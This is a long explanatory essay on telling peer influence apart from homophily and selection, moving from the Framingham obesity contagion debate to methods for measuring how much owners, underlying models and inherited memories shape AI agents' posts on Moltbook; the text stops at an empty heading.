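When Cohen-Cole and Fletcher adjusted for the adolescents' environment, all three effects shrank and lost significance. According to *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?*, the adjustment for acne and headaches gave each school its own baseline. Much of the apparent contagion may therefore have come from the schools. Christakis and Fowler thought this was less of a problem in Framingham, where friends did not all share one building and the effect on weight did not depend on how far apart they lived. Lyons took the lack of a distance effect as a sign of homophily, because friends who rarely meet have little chance to influence each other but may still be alike.

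### Using two negative controls

A single negative control can reveal confounding under fairly weak assumptions, but removing the confounding takes much stronger ones. Naoki Egami and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen, in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls* (2021), showed that a pair of controls can remove it under weaker assumptions than a single control needs. One control is an outcome that the friend cannot affect, and the other is an exposure that cannot affect the person, like the death of an ex-wife in the study of widowers.

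In a simplified example of how the pair works, one hidden trait affects Ian's weight gain and acne, and is also related to the weight gain of Joey, his current friend, and of a former friend he no longer sees. Acne is the control outcome, and the former friend's weight gain is the control exposure. Among people whose current friends gained the same amount, each extra kilogram gained by the former friend is associated with 0.2 kg more weight gain for Ian and 0.1 points more on an acne scale. Influence can't explain either association, so both must come from the hidden trait, which therefore adds two kilograms to Ian's weight gain for every point it adds to his acne score. Subtracting twice the acne score from Ian's weight gain removes the trait's effect. Regressing the result on Joey's weight gain then recovers the effect of contagion.

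Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen's general method does not require straight-line relationships like these, and it allows for dependence between people in the network. It does require both controls to be associated with the hidden confounders. If a second hidden trait affected weight but not acne, the subtraction in the example would not remove that trait's effect. The correction would also be wrong if the former friend still influenced Ian, or if Joey affected Ian's acne.

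### Which claims survived

The clustering held up best. Thomas (2012), in *The Social Contagion Hypothesis*, considered it the strongest part of the studies and, for a completely recorded network, "essentially beyond reproach". But Framingham's record of friendships was far from complete. Lyons accepted that obesity clustered to three steps in the recorded network but not that it did so in real life, because two people recorded as friends of friends may be direct friends whose tie nobody recorded. Christakis and Fowler answered that they also found clustering to at least three steps in the adolescent survey, where people could name up to ten friends and 90% named fewer.

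They also qualified their phrase "three degrees of influence", calling it evocative and acknowledging that the evidence for it so far showed clustering.

Tyler VanderWeele tested the claim about influence in 2011 with a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result away. A hidden trait that doubled the risk of obesity would explain the whole 57% increase if 90% of the people whose friends became obese had it, compared with 21% of everyone else, a very large imbalance. An imbalance of 30% to 23% would be enough to bring the bottom of the interval, 6%, down to zero. For mutual friends, bringing even the bottom of the interval to zero would take an imbalance as large as the first.

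Christakis and Fowler quote VanderWeele as finding the effects for obesity and quitting smoking "reasonably robust to possible latent homophily or environmental confounding", subject to certain assumptions. The effects for happiness and loneliness were less robust, and hidden factors could easily explain those for the negative controls, height, acne and headaches. Obesity therefore does differ from the negative controls. But VanderWeele's sensitivity analysis starts from the regression's estimates, so it does not answer Lyons's objections to the regression.

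In *Statistical Tests for Contagion in Observational Social Network Studies*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2012) avoided the regression and relied on the idea that fixed traits can determine how often two friends gain weight but cannot coordinate when they gain it. In some pairs, each friend gains an unusual amount in just one of four periods, either the second or the third. If nobody influences anybody, and each person's chance of gaining depends only on fixed traits and what happened in the previous period, the friends in these pairs should gain in different periods as often as in the same one. This holds however many hidden traits there are and however strongly they shape friendships.

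Ver Steeg and Galstyan tried tests of this kind on Shalizi and Thomas's two simulations, adapting the first slightly. The tests gave no false alarm when there was only homophily and detected copying when there was contagion. In a preliminary analysis of Framingham friends, the weight-gain data ruled out the model without contagion with 99% confidence.

Outside events are the weak point, because they can also make friends gain weight at the same time. Ver Steeg and Galstyan tried to reduce this problem by counting only gains above the median for each period. A model with both homophily and contagion could account for the weight data but not the smoking data, however strong they allowed contagion to be. They suggested that changing laws and restrictions on smoking had affected many people at once.

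Some contagion in body weight therefore remains a reasonable reading of the Framingham data. The figures of 57% and 171% have much weaker support because they depend on the disputed regression. The argument from the direction of friendship also doesn't separate influence from homophily. Researchers still disagree about how much this matters in practice. Christakis and Fowler cite simulations by Theodore Iwashyna and colleagues in which the regression reliably detected influence even though people chose friends on a hidden trait related to the outcome. Shalizi and Thomas's simulation shows that the regression can also fail, and nobody knows which simulation is closer to Framingham.

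### How large the error can be

Researchers had no correct answer to compare the Framingham estimates with. Studies of online behavior come closer to providing one, because companies record what millions of people do and can run experiments on them.

Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan (2009) studied how a mobile service spread among 27.4 million instant-messaging users. They matched users whose friends had adopted the service with users who were equally likely to have such friends but had none. Earlier methods overstated influence by 300 to 700% compared with the matched estimates. Homophily accounted for more than half of what had looked like contagion. They had no experiment to check the matching against.

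Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, used 220 million observations from a randomized trial to measure directly how peers affect the spread of information and media on Facebook. They then replaced the trial's control group with 677 million observations of people who had not been randomized, as an observational study would have to do. To make these people comparable, they used propensity scores, which estimate each person's probability of exposure from their measured characteristics.

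| Adjustment | Result | Estimate if the true effect is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Overstated the effect by 320% | 4.2 |
| Demographics and other common variables | Little reduction in bias | Not much below 4.2 |
| Past behavior closely related to the outcome | Removed 91% of the bias | About 1.3 |
| More than 3,700 past behaviors | Removed over 97% of the bias | Less than 1.1 |

The full adjustment gave results statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's. Most of the correction came from a record of closely related behavior. Age, sex and similar variables, which researchers most often have, were nearly useless. How much of a hidden trait a behavioral record captures evidently depends on the case. Facebook had detailed records of earlier acts much like the one under study, whereas the Framingham data had body weights taken every few years.

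### Assigning the tie or the exposure

A researcher who controls who meets whom does not need to measure why people become friends. *Social Networks and Causal Inference* (VanderWeele and An, 2013) gives the example of Bruce Sacerdote's study of roommates whom their college had paired at random. Sacerdote found that students' academic achievement affected their roommates' grades and social activities.

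Roommates still share a room. If it faces a noisy street, both may sleep badly and get poor grades. VanderWeele and An recommend using a characteristic from before the students met, which the shared room could not have caused. Michael Kremer and Dan Levy did this with drinking. They found that how much students drank in the year before college predicted how much their randomly assigned roommates drank at college.

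A roommate study of weight seems to conflict with the Framingham findings. According to *An Actor-Based Model of Social Network Influence on Adolescent Body Size*, researchers found that having an obese roommate reduced weight gain among college women, perhaps through eating behavior. This shows that even the direction of an effect may differ between kinds of tie. It does not refute contagion between friends, because roommates need not be friends or admire each other.

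A badly chosen regression can also mislead researchers even when they assign people to groups at random. In *The Perils of Peer Effects* (2014), Joshua Angrist warned about regressing each person's outcome on their group's average outcome. If the average includes the person, the coefficient is exactly 1 even if nobody influenced anybody, because the covariance of individual outcomes with group averages always equals the variance of the averages. Leaving each person out of their own average does not solve the problem, because the coefficient then reflects anything that makes members of a group alike. Angrist put more trust in designs that change people's peers in ways unrelated to their own characteristics, and judged that such designs had found few socially important effects.

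When researchers can't assign social ties, they can assign an encouragement to some people and measure its effect on those people's existing contacts. Esther Duflo and Emmanuel Saez studied attendance at a university fair about retirement plans. In some departments, part of the staff received a notice, while in others nobody did. Employees who got no notice were more likely to attend if some of their colleagues had received one. Comparing notified and unnotified people within one department would have missed this, because attendance may have risen in both groups.

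The experiment shows that the notices affected people who did not receive them, but not that one colleague's attendance caused another's. A colleague who received a notice could have mentioned the fair without attending it. Encouragement isolates contagion of a behavior only if it affects the second person through the first person's behavior and in no other way.

Natural events sometimes serve as the encouragement. After a 1980 earthquake in southern Italy, the government exempted some young men from military service. Piero Cipollone and Alfonso Rosolia found that these men's high school graduation rate rose by over 2 percentage points. The rate for women, who were never subject to the draft, rose by about 2 points, which they attributed to the influence of male schoolmates. VanderWeele and An object that the earthquake may have changed local jobs, or brought relief money that kept women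 in school, which would make the estimate of peer influence too high.

Experiments have confirmed that some behaviors spread. Christakis and Fowler cite their own laboratory study, in which cooperation in a money game spread to three degrees of separation. They also cite a randomized trial with 61 million people on Facebook that found influence between users.

### What a credible claim has had to show

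Researchers who want to persuade skeptics that one party influenced another have had to provide most of the following:

- a measure of the supposed cause from before the two parties shared an environment, or at least from before the outcome
- an adjustment for earlier behavior closely related to the outcome, since demographics alone remove little bias
- a null result from the same method for an outcome that cannot spread but has similar hidden causes
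- a reason to think that no outside event affected both parties at once
- a direct test of any difference the argument relies on, with intervals that allow for dependence between people
- random assignment of the tie or the exposure, or else a calculation of how strong a hidden trait would have to be to explain the result

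## Applying the contagion results to owners and agents

Researchers can replace an agent's underlying model by changing one setting, and they can run the same agent many times from the same starting point. They cannot replace a person's character in this way to see whether that person still follows a friend's example. For agents, owner influence and the model's contribution can therefore be defined exactly, and an experiment could in principle measure them. But most of the available data come from agents whose owners chose the model, wrote some of the files and decided where the agent would post. Such data present the same difficulties as the friendship studies.

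### Owner effect, model effect and interaction

Let Y(o, m) be some measurable feature of an agent's conduct, such as rude replies per hundred, when the agent has owner set-up o and runs on model m. The set-up includes the owner's instructions, data and involvement. Models give varying output from identical input, so Y(o, m) is an average over many runs under the same conditions. For two set-ups, o and o\*, and two models, m and m\*:

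- The *owner effect* on model m is Y(o, m) − Y(o\*, m).
- The *model effect* under set-up o is Y(o, m) − Y(o, m\*).
- The *interaction* is Y(o, m) − Y(o\*, m) − Y(o, m\*) + Y(o\*, m\*).

The interaction is the owner effect on m minus the owner effect on m\*. When it is zero, changing the set-up has the same effect on both models. Medical statisticians use the same expressions. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls the effect of one factor with the other held fixed a "controlled direct effect".

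An owner's effect can only be measured against an alternative set-up, o\*. Natural choices for o\* include OpenClaw's default files and another owner's files. A model's disposition is what its Y(o, m) values have in common across many set-ups that contain no request for the behavior.

Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article on genetics, argued that the real object of study is a table listing the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. For agents, the table would list the conduct for every combination of set-up and model. Field data fill in very little of it, because each agent usually runs on one main model at a time.

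### The owner-agent causal graph

A causal graph for field data needs these arrows:

- The owner's traits affect the instructions, the data, the choice of model, and the decision to deploy the agent, including where and for how long.
- The instructions, the data and the model affect the agent's conduct.
- The owner's traits affect what the owner writes elsewhere, for example on X.
- Outside events affect both the owner's writing and the agent's conduct.
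- The agent's conduct may affect the owner's later writing and whether the owner keeps the agent.

An owner's traits can shape an agent's conduct through the owner's instructions and data. Selection can also make the two alike, if the owner's traits affect which model they choose or whether they deploy an agent at all. Either process could make an agent's posts resemble its owner's posts on X, so a researcher who only compares the posts cannot tell which process caused the resemblance.

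The graph for owners and agents is simpler in one respect than the one for friends. Hidden traits of both friends affect whether they become friends, but here the owner alone creates the tie. A researcher could not record everything about Joey, but can record the model's name and version in place of all its traits, known or unknown, and this closes the path through model choice.

The owner's hidden traits remain a problem because a single trait, such as an interest in cryptocurrency, may affect the owner's files, the model and the forum community. Agents can also influence owners, and the data from Luo and colleagues don't rule this out. They wrote that the owners' Twitter histories predate the agents, but they collected up to ten of each owner's most recent tweets on 7 February 2026, five days after the last agent posts in their data, and did not exclude tweets written after the agent was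 created. Some of those tweets may repeat what the agents had said.

### Resemblance from selection alone

An invented example shows how much resemblance selection can produce. Half of all owners write tersely and half are wordy. One available model is terse and the other is wordy, and 80% of owners choose the model that matches their own style. The model alone determines how the agent writes. Among 1,000 owners:

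| | Agent on the terse model | Agent on the wordy model |
|---|---|---|
| Terse owners | 400 | 100 |
| Wordy owners | 100 | 400 |

If terse counts as −1 and wordy as +1, the product of the owner's and agent's scores is +1 in 80% of pairs and −1 in the other 20%, so the average product is 0.6. Both scores have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so their correlation is also 0.6, even though no owner has influenced any agent.

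A permutation test would still reject chance. Randomly re-pairing these owners and agents gives correlations that center on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so 0.6 is about 19 standard deviations away. The test shows that agents resemble their own owners more than they resemble other agents' owners, so the resemblance can't come only from conditions common to everyone on the forum. But the test can't separate owner influence from selection or direct posting, because all three tie an agent to a particular owner.

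Among agents on the same model, writing style is unrelated to the owner's. Of the 500 agents on the terse model, 400 have terse owners and 100 have wordy ones, but all 500 write the same way. A researcher could therefore control for the model by shuffling agents only among owners who use the same one. In the example, every such shuffle gives a correlation of exactly 0.6 again, so the correlation in the real pairing reflects only the choice of model.

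Luo and colleagues ran a restricted test of this sort for topics. They shuffled agents only among pairs that mentioned the same combination of six topics, and 28 of 30 stylistic, emotional and moral features still matched better in the real pairs. A similar test could shuffle agents only among those with the same underlying model, but the profile data they collected did not include the model. They also did not include the owner's choice of model in the four channels they considered: the agent's public biography, its configuration files, the platform's automatic copying of tweets, and accumulated interaction.

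Selection need not be strong to matter when the observed correlations are small. With two models, and with owners' traits affecting conduct only through the choice between them:

correlation(owner, agent) = correlation(owner, model) × correlation(model, agent)

Suppose the two correlations on the right are 0.25 and 0.27. In the terse-and-wordy example, a correlation of 0.25 would mean that 62.5% of owners chose the matching model. A correlation of 0.27 means that the model accounts for about 7% of the variation in agents' style. The product of the two correlations is about 0.07, close to the median correlation of 0.067 across the 43 features that Luo and colleagues measured. Selection this strong is therefore enough to produce a typical correlation in their data, though the arithmetic doesn't show that it did. For selection to explain the correlations across features, the choice of model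 would also have to be related to many features at once.

With more than two models, an upper limit replaces the formula. If agents' conduct depends on owners' traits only through the model, the correlation between the traits and the conduct can't exceed √(share of variance in owners' traits that lies between models × share of variance in agents' conduct that lies between models).

Selection can also occur within a single model. In another invented case, all agents run on the same model, and half turn out terse by chance, regardless of their owners' style. Owners keep every agent that matches their own style and abandon three-quarters of those that don't. Of 200 new agents, all 100 that match survive, along with 25 of the 100 that don't. So 80% of the surviving agents match, and the correlation between owner and agent style is again 0.6. Shuffling within models would not detect this selection,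 but records of abandoned agents would.

### When owner and model interact

Set-up and model can also combine to produce conduct that neither would produce alone. In the following invented scores, a higher number means more aggressive bargaining by the agent:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle owner | 10 | 20 |
| Pushy owner | 20 | 60 |

A gentle owner's agent on model A scores 10 points, and a pushy owner's agent on model B scores 60. Changing either the owner or the model alone raises the score from 10 to 20, and then changing the other raises it to 60. The owner's contribution is therefore 10 points when the owner changes first and 40 when the model changes first. Averaging the two orders would credit 25 points to each, but that is only a convention for dividing credit. The interaction is 60 − 20 − 20 + 10 = 30 points, which require both the pushy owner and model B.

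Lewontin described two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution. If one mixes mortar and the other lays bricks, it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin also distinguished dividing an outcome among interacting causes from finding out which of two alternative causes produced it. An owner either dictated a post or did not, even if nobody can find out which. If the owner did not dictate it, there may be no correct percentage of the post to attribute to the owner.

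Researchers often avoid this difficulty by dividing up the *variance*, the spread of scores across many agents. If the four combinations in the table are equally common, differences between owners account for about 42% of the variance, differences between models for another 42%, and the interaction for 15%. With the same four scores, the owners' share rises to 82% if 90% of both kinds of owner use model B, and falls to 36% if 90% use model A.

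Removing one source of variation can increase the total, so a platform that required all agents to use one model could make them less alike. If everybody in the equal mixture moved to model B, the variance would rise from 369 to 400, because model B responds more strongly to pushy owners.

In real experiments, the results depend heavily on the chosen conditions. *Stable Personas* (2026) assigned personas of different intensities to several models and attributed 92.3% of the variance in the models' self-reports to the persona and 0.3% to the model. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) kept the structure of a task the same while changing its story, for example from a medical setting to a crime. The story explained 5 to 31 times more variance than the persona did. These results are compatible. The experimenters chose how widely the personas, models and stories varied, so neither result measures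 how much real owners influence real agents.

Whether there is an interaction can also depend on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios, as the reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* explains for disease risks. If the pushy owner's score on model B had been 40 instead of 60, pushiness would have doubled the score on both models, but it would have added 10 points on model A and 20 on model B. There would then have been an interaction in points but not in ratios.

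### Whether choosing a model counts as influence

Counting the choice of model as selection works for questions about steering, such as whether new instructions would change an agent's conduct, but less well for questions of responsibility. A person who knowingly hires a violent guard is partly to blame for the violence, even if they give no orders.

A method from medical statistics keeps both parts in view. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, discuss a way of dividing a total effect when a cause works partly through an intermediate step and also interacts with it. Here the cause is the owner's pushiness and the intermediate step is the choice of model. Suppose gentle owners always choose model A and pushy owners always choose model B. The total effect of pushiness is then 50 points, made up of the following:

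- 10 points from pushy instructions alone, as they would act on model A.
- 10 points from the choice of model B alone, as it would act with gentle instructions.
- 30 points from the combination, which arises because pushy owners choose the model that responds most to pushiness.

The method's fourth component, called the reference interaction, is zero here because gentle owners already use the reference model.

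An inquiry into everything that followed from the owner's decisions would count all 50 points. An inquiry into only the owner's steering of model B would count 40, since gentle instructions would lower the score from 60 to 20. Giving the same pushy owner model A would also lower the score by 40. The owner and the supplier of model B could each have prevented most of the harm, so their shares of responsibility need not add up to 100%.

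How deliberately the owner chose the model also matters. According to OpenClaw's *Models CLI*, a new installation with OpenAI credentials and no configured main model selects GPT-6 Astra. The model may then show only which company the owner already had an account with. This is still selection if certain kinds of people are more likely to have such accounts, but it is weak evidence that the owner wanted the model's traits.

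### Owners who switch models

Owners who change models fill in a second cell of the table. Labor economists use job changes in the same way, to separate what workers bring to a job from how generously firms pay. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, explain the standard model, which John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis introduced in 1999. With owners in place of workers and underlying models in place of firms, it becomes:

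Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + ψₘ + βXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the conduct of owner i's agent in week t. αᵢ is the owner's lasting contribution, and ψₘ is the contribution of the model the agent runs on that week. X stands for measured circumstances, such as the topics in the feed, and ε stands for everything else.

When an owner switches from model A to model B, αᵢ cancels out of the before-and-after difference. The average change among such owners, adjusted for X, estimates ψ for B minus ψ for A. Comparing owners who never switch doesn't give this estimate, because any difference between them might come from α or ψ. Owners who switch between A and C, together with owners who switch between B and C, also allow A and B to be compared. But if no chain of switchers connects two models, the difference between their ψ values can't be estimated from the data.

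Researchers can then divide up the variance:

Var(Y − βX) = Var(α) + Var(ψ) + 2Cov(α, ψ) + Var(ε)

The covariance term measures sorting. It is positive if owners who make their agents more aggressive also tend to choose more aggressive models. For American earnings between 2007 and 2013, Bonhomme and colleagues cite estimates of 59% for workers, 10% for firms and 13% for the covariance.

This covariance term can miss the kind of sorting that matters most for agents. In the example of terse and wordy owners, people sorted themselves strongly by their own style, but nobody influenced an agent, so every α was zero and so was the covariance. The term measures sorting by owners' effects on their agents, which may differ from sorting by the owners' own traits. To detect sorting by traits, a researcher would have to correlate the owners' own writing with the estimated ψ of their models.

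Because of noise, the method also tends to overstate the variance between firms and understate the covariance when few workers change jobs. Bonhomme and colleagues report that across five countries, a correction lowered the firms' share from 12–24% to 5–17%. It also made all five covariances positive, when three had been negative. A popular model might have thousands of switchers, but the owners' components would be noisy, since half of the agents that Luo and colleagues matched to owners had posted no more than twice.

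The equation also assumes that a model adds the same amount for every owner. In the bargaining example, switching from A to B would add 10 points for gentle owners and 40 for pushy ones, so the estimate would depend on which owners switched.

Owners may switch models for a reason connected with the agent's recent conduct. Economists use the term *exogenous mobility* for the assumption that they don't. Under this assumption, lasting traits can affect the choice of model, but temporary ups and downs can't. Suppose an agent's weekly rudeness score varies around 20 points, and its owner switches models after a week at 30. Even if the new model is no different, the score will tend to fall by about 10 points the next week. A plot of the agent's conduct in the weeks before the switch can reveal a spike like this, though it can't rule out every reason for switching.

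OpenClaw might provide some better model switches. It can move an agent to a fallback model when the main one is unavailable, and it switches back when the main one recovers. The owner doesn't choose when this happens, so these switches would be closer to random. But they are usually temporary, and the fallback model still sees what the main model wrote earlier in the session.

Owners may also rewrite their files or move to different software when they change models. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), an agent kept its identity and memories when it moved from GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex program to Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. According to the report on that move, it does not isolate an effect of the model, because the surrounding program changed at the same time.

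### Memories that an earlier model wrote

Even if the owner changes only the model setting, the new model inherits notes that the old one wrote. The economists' equation doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a past employer has no effect on current wages.

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) measured the effect with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model summarized 48 artificial histories in notes. Each then answered 160 questions per history from its own notes and from the other model's. The answers were random codes that neither model could have learned in training.

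| Model answering | Notes by Llama | Notes by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% correct | 47.5% correct |
| Qwen | 33.9% correct | 47.2% correct |

If an agent switched from Llama to Qwen and kept its notes, its accuracy would fall from 37.6% to 33.9%. This would make Qwen look worse, although Qwen does almost 10 points better than Llama when each uses its own notes. An agent that switched from Qwen to Llama and kept its notes would show no real change. Accuracy depended more on which model wrote the notes than on which model read them, so someone comparing results before and after a switch would blame or credit the wrong model. When both models had to record facts in a fixed format, changing which one wrote the notes altered accuracy by about a tenth of a point at most.

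Stored notes can affect an agent's conduct as well as its recall. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories that described traits such as impatience or cost-consciousness, then set tasks in which those traits should not have mattered. The models chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. If an agent's old model had wrongly noted that the owner was impatient, the new model might act on that note for months. A study that attributed all the agent's files to the owner would count this as owner influence.

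The fuller notation is therefore Y(o, w, m), where w is the model that wrote the memories. Separating w from o requires a record of who wrote each entry and, ideally, the original conversations. Goyal and Ray tried to bring inherited notes up to 90% of the accuracy the new model achieved with fresh notes. Rewriting the notes without the original history never met that target. Rebuilding them from the history met it in 34 of 48 cases when Qwen rebuilt them and in none when Llama did, because Llama reached its output limit before finishing.

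### The full swap design

A full swap would fill in the whole table by running every owner's files on every model. With 200 owners, 4 models, 3 feeds and 5 repeats, it would take 12,000 runs. The following precautions address known problems:

- **Copy the complete workspace after first-run set-up.** *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how OpenClaw creates a file with the agent's name and self-description during set-up. If researchers copied the workspace earlier, each copy could acquire a different identity.
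- **Make the copies read-only.** In *Learning on the Job* (2026), models worked from each other's frozen memories, without permission to add to them, in four trials per task. Every trial therefore began from the same state.
- **Pin the model and log every call.** OpenClaw can use a cheaper model for small internal tasks as well as fallbacks for the main one. A model that the user selects for a session has no fallback, so a failure is visible.
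- **Begin each run in a new session.** *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models' default persona drifts during long coding sessions, and that condensing the conversation does not reliably restore it.
- **Replay the same recorded feeds, on several subjects.** In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, a classifier that tried to recognize a persona from its behavior in a different story was right 10.4% of the time, when guessing would have achieved 10%. An owner effect on one feed might not carry over to another.
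- **Repeat every combination.** Without repeats, random variation between runs looks like interaction.
- **Add the default files as an extra "owner", and a version padded with neutral text.** The default files provide a reference point, and the padding shows whether a longer input changes conduct regardless of its content.

Researchers could then compute two correlations for each trait. The first is between the owner's writing and the agent's conduct averaged over all the models, which removes the effect of the owner's choice of model. The second is between the owner's writing and the chosen model's conduct with default files, which removes the effect of everything the owner put in. In the terse-and-wordy example, the first is zero and the second is 0.6. The second requires only each owner's public writing and the name of the model.

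The swap has limits. Frozen files leave out the corrections and requests that owners make while the agent is working. A recorded feed can't respond to the agent. Files an owner happened to like and kept would count toward the owner effect, though the owner only selected them. Memories still carry the influence of the model that wrote them unless researchers rebuild them with each model. Owners who hand over private files to researchers may also differ from those who refuse.

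### Negative controls for agents

Field studies can't include a full swap, but they could use a control outcome, as the acne and height tests did. It should be something that an owner can't pass on to an agent but that the choice of model affects. A model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it knows of no events, would meet both conditions if the agent had no web access or recent files. If wordy owners' agents had later cutoffs, owner influence could not be the reason. Wordy people would have to be choosing newer models, which might also be wordier.

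A second control replaces the owner with somebody similar. Shalizi and Thomas interpreted the study of ex-wives as adding a third person who is equally similar but has no influence. For an agent, that person could be another owner who uses the same model, posts in the same communities and has a similar biography. If the agent resembles this stranger as much as its own owner, the comparison is no evidence of influence. If it resembles its owner more, the excess is at best an upper limit on the owner's influence, because no stranger matches the owner on every hidden trait that affects selection.

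With volunteers, a researcher could run a stronger control by dividing each owner's documents at random, giving the agent one half and withholding the other. Details found only in the withheld half should not appear in the agent's posts more often than in posts by other people's agents. If they did, the owner might be posting directly or mentioning them in conversation. Finding details from the half the agent received more often than details from the withheld half would be evidence of owner influence, because the halves were chosen at random and share the same owner, model and community.

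## Comparing agents' posts with their owners' own writing

Researchers can't run a full swap on agents they don't control, but they can compare what an agent posts with what its owner writes elsewhere. Luo and colleagues compared agents' Moltbook posts with their owners' tweets for 10,659 pairs and found a weak resemblance. They concluded that agents take on their owners' behavior, probably through everyday interaction, but the evidence about where the resemblance comes from is much weaker than the evidence that it exists.

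### The matched pairs

The posts come from Moltbook's first week, up to 2 February 2026. Luo and colleagues started with the 17,745 posting agents that had a linked X account and dropped those whose owners had tweeted only the message that claims an agent, along with a few other cases. They collected up to ten recent tweets per owner, leaving out replies and retweets. This gave them 69,559 tweets and 44,588 agent posts. The median agent had posted twice, while one had posted 2,086 times.

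They then pooled each owner's tweets and each agent's posts and measured 43 features, mostly with simple counts and standard word lists. For each feature they computed a rank correlation, which is positive if owners who rank high among owners tend to have agents that rank high among agents. General differences between people and agents don't affect this correlation. For example, the agents were much more positive in tone than their owners, but an unusually gloomy owner could still have an agent that was gloomy compared with other agents.

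| Group | Examples | Significant features | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Words about cryptocurrency, AI or trading | 5 of 6 | 0.101 |
| Values | Moral vocabulary, political leaning | 6 of 7 | 0.043 |
| Affect | Positive and negative wording, anger | 10 of 12 | 0.064 |
| Style | Capital letters, pronouns, text length | 16 of 18 | 0.077 |
| All | | 37 of 43 | 0.067 |

The significance counts are corrected for the number of features tested. The highest correlations were for capital letters (0.174), cryptocurrency (0.166), negative wording (0.153) and words such as "they" and "she" (0.142). Slang, joy, fear, hashtags and mentions of other users showed no reliable link, and neither did one of the two measures of political leaning, which covered only 295 pairs. The same 37 features also correlated more strongly in the real pairs than in 10,000 random re-pairings of owners and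 agents, but selection could also produce this result.

### How weak the resemblance is

A correlation of 0.067 means owners' ranks account for less than half a percent of the variation in agents' ranks. If both traits followed a normal distribution, an owner above the median would have an agent above the median about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For capital letters, the figure would be about 56%.

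Luo and colleagues also used a language model to compare whole texts. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. True pairs had an average similarity of 0.288, and random pairs 0.205. Similarity varied widely among true pairs (standard deviation 0.171), so many of them scored below the random average. An appendix gives an effect size of 96 for the gap between the two averages. Because that figure compares the gap with the tiny spread of averages over thousands of random pairs, it shows that the gap is real but not whether it is large.

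The true resemblance could be stronger than these correlations, because two posts and a handful of tweets are a poor measure of anyone's habits. If only 30% of the variation in each score reflected a lasting trait and the rest were noise, a true correlation of 0.22 would appear as about 0.067. The correlation for cryptocurrency rose from 0.166 to 0.219 among the 2,258 owners with ten tweets, which fits this explanation. The word lists also add noise because they match the beginnings of words, so "eth" (for the currency Ethereum) also picks up "ethical", and "sol" (for Solana) picks up "solution".

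For comparison, Luo and colleagues write that one person's style is consistent across platforms at only about 0.10 to 0.15. By that standard, an agent would be roughly half as similar to its owner as the owner is to themselves. But the source they cite, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), didn't follow anyone from one platform to another. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* tests whether a film character's reply echoes small words, such as articles and prepositions, from the line before it. It uses about 220,000 exchanges from 617 films and compares the results with conversations on Twitter. It measures, for example, how much more likely a reply is to contain an article when the previous line contained one. A proper benchmark would apply the same 43 measures to people who write both on X and on a forum such as Reddit.

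### Tests of where it comes from

Luo and colleagues tried to narrow down the four channels they had considered, and favored accumulated interaction with the owner.

The resemblance between agents' posts and their owners' writing persisted among agents without a bio. In about 5,300 pairs of these agents and their owners, 33 of the 37 features remained significant, and the median correlation was 0.074, slightly higher than in the full sample. If the resemblance came from a deliberate set-up that the bio reflects, it should have been weaker in these pairs.

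This makes the bio itself an unlikely cause, but we can infer little from it about the hidden files. The agent writes its own bio when it registers, so an agent without one may still have a SOUL.md or USER.md that its owner edited. About half of these early agents had no bio, whereas *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found one on 94.1% of profiles in data that ran to 9 March. Having a bio may therefore depend more on when an agent registered than on how much work its owner did.

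Bios also predict posts poorly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched the topic of their bio. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that agents kept only loosely to their declared personas, and less so the more they interacted. So even if hidden files caused all of the resemblance between agents' posts and their owners' writing, we would have little reason to expect less resemblance among agents without bios.

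Luo and colleagues scored how similar each agent was to its owner in topics, values, affect and style. Pairs that were more similar on one tended slightly to be more similar on the others. The six correlations between these scores averaged 0.092, ranging from 0.027 for topics and affect to 0.224 for affect and style. The correlation between affect and style may be inflated because the program that rates sentiment uses capitals, emoji and punctuation, which also count as style.

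Luo and colleagues argue that long interaction would produce this coherence, but that adjusting one trait at a time would not. They concede that an owner could also set everything in one comprehensive configuration. Such a configuration can be short, since a SOUL.md describing "a sarcastic libertarian trader" sets topics, values and tone in four words. Direct posting would also produce coherence, because people who write their agents' posts bring all their own habits to them.

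**Shuffling within topics.** Cryptocurrency enthusiasts may share a way of writing, so an agent that only picked up its owner's subject might seem to have picked up the owner's style. Shuffling the agent-owner pairs within groups that mentioned the same topics checks for this, and the resemblance held for 28 of 30 features. This is the paper's most informative test, because it shows that a shared subject can't explain most of the resemblance. The control is coarse, though, because an agent that wrote "token" once fell into the same group as one that wrote only about tokens.

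Moltbook might have fed owners' tweets to their agents. Luo and colleagues consider this unlikely because Moltbook's privacy policy lists no permission to read tweets, and buying that access for 1.6 million accounts would have been expensive. This argument from documents is reasonable, but it doesn't cover agents that look up their owners on the web or read their owners' X biographies, which Moltbook's API supplies.

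These tests mostly compare one form of owner influence with another. Edited files and everyday conversation are both forms of it, so even a decisive result in favor of conversation would not help confirm or rule out selection or direct posting.

### Missing controls

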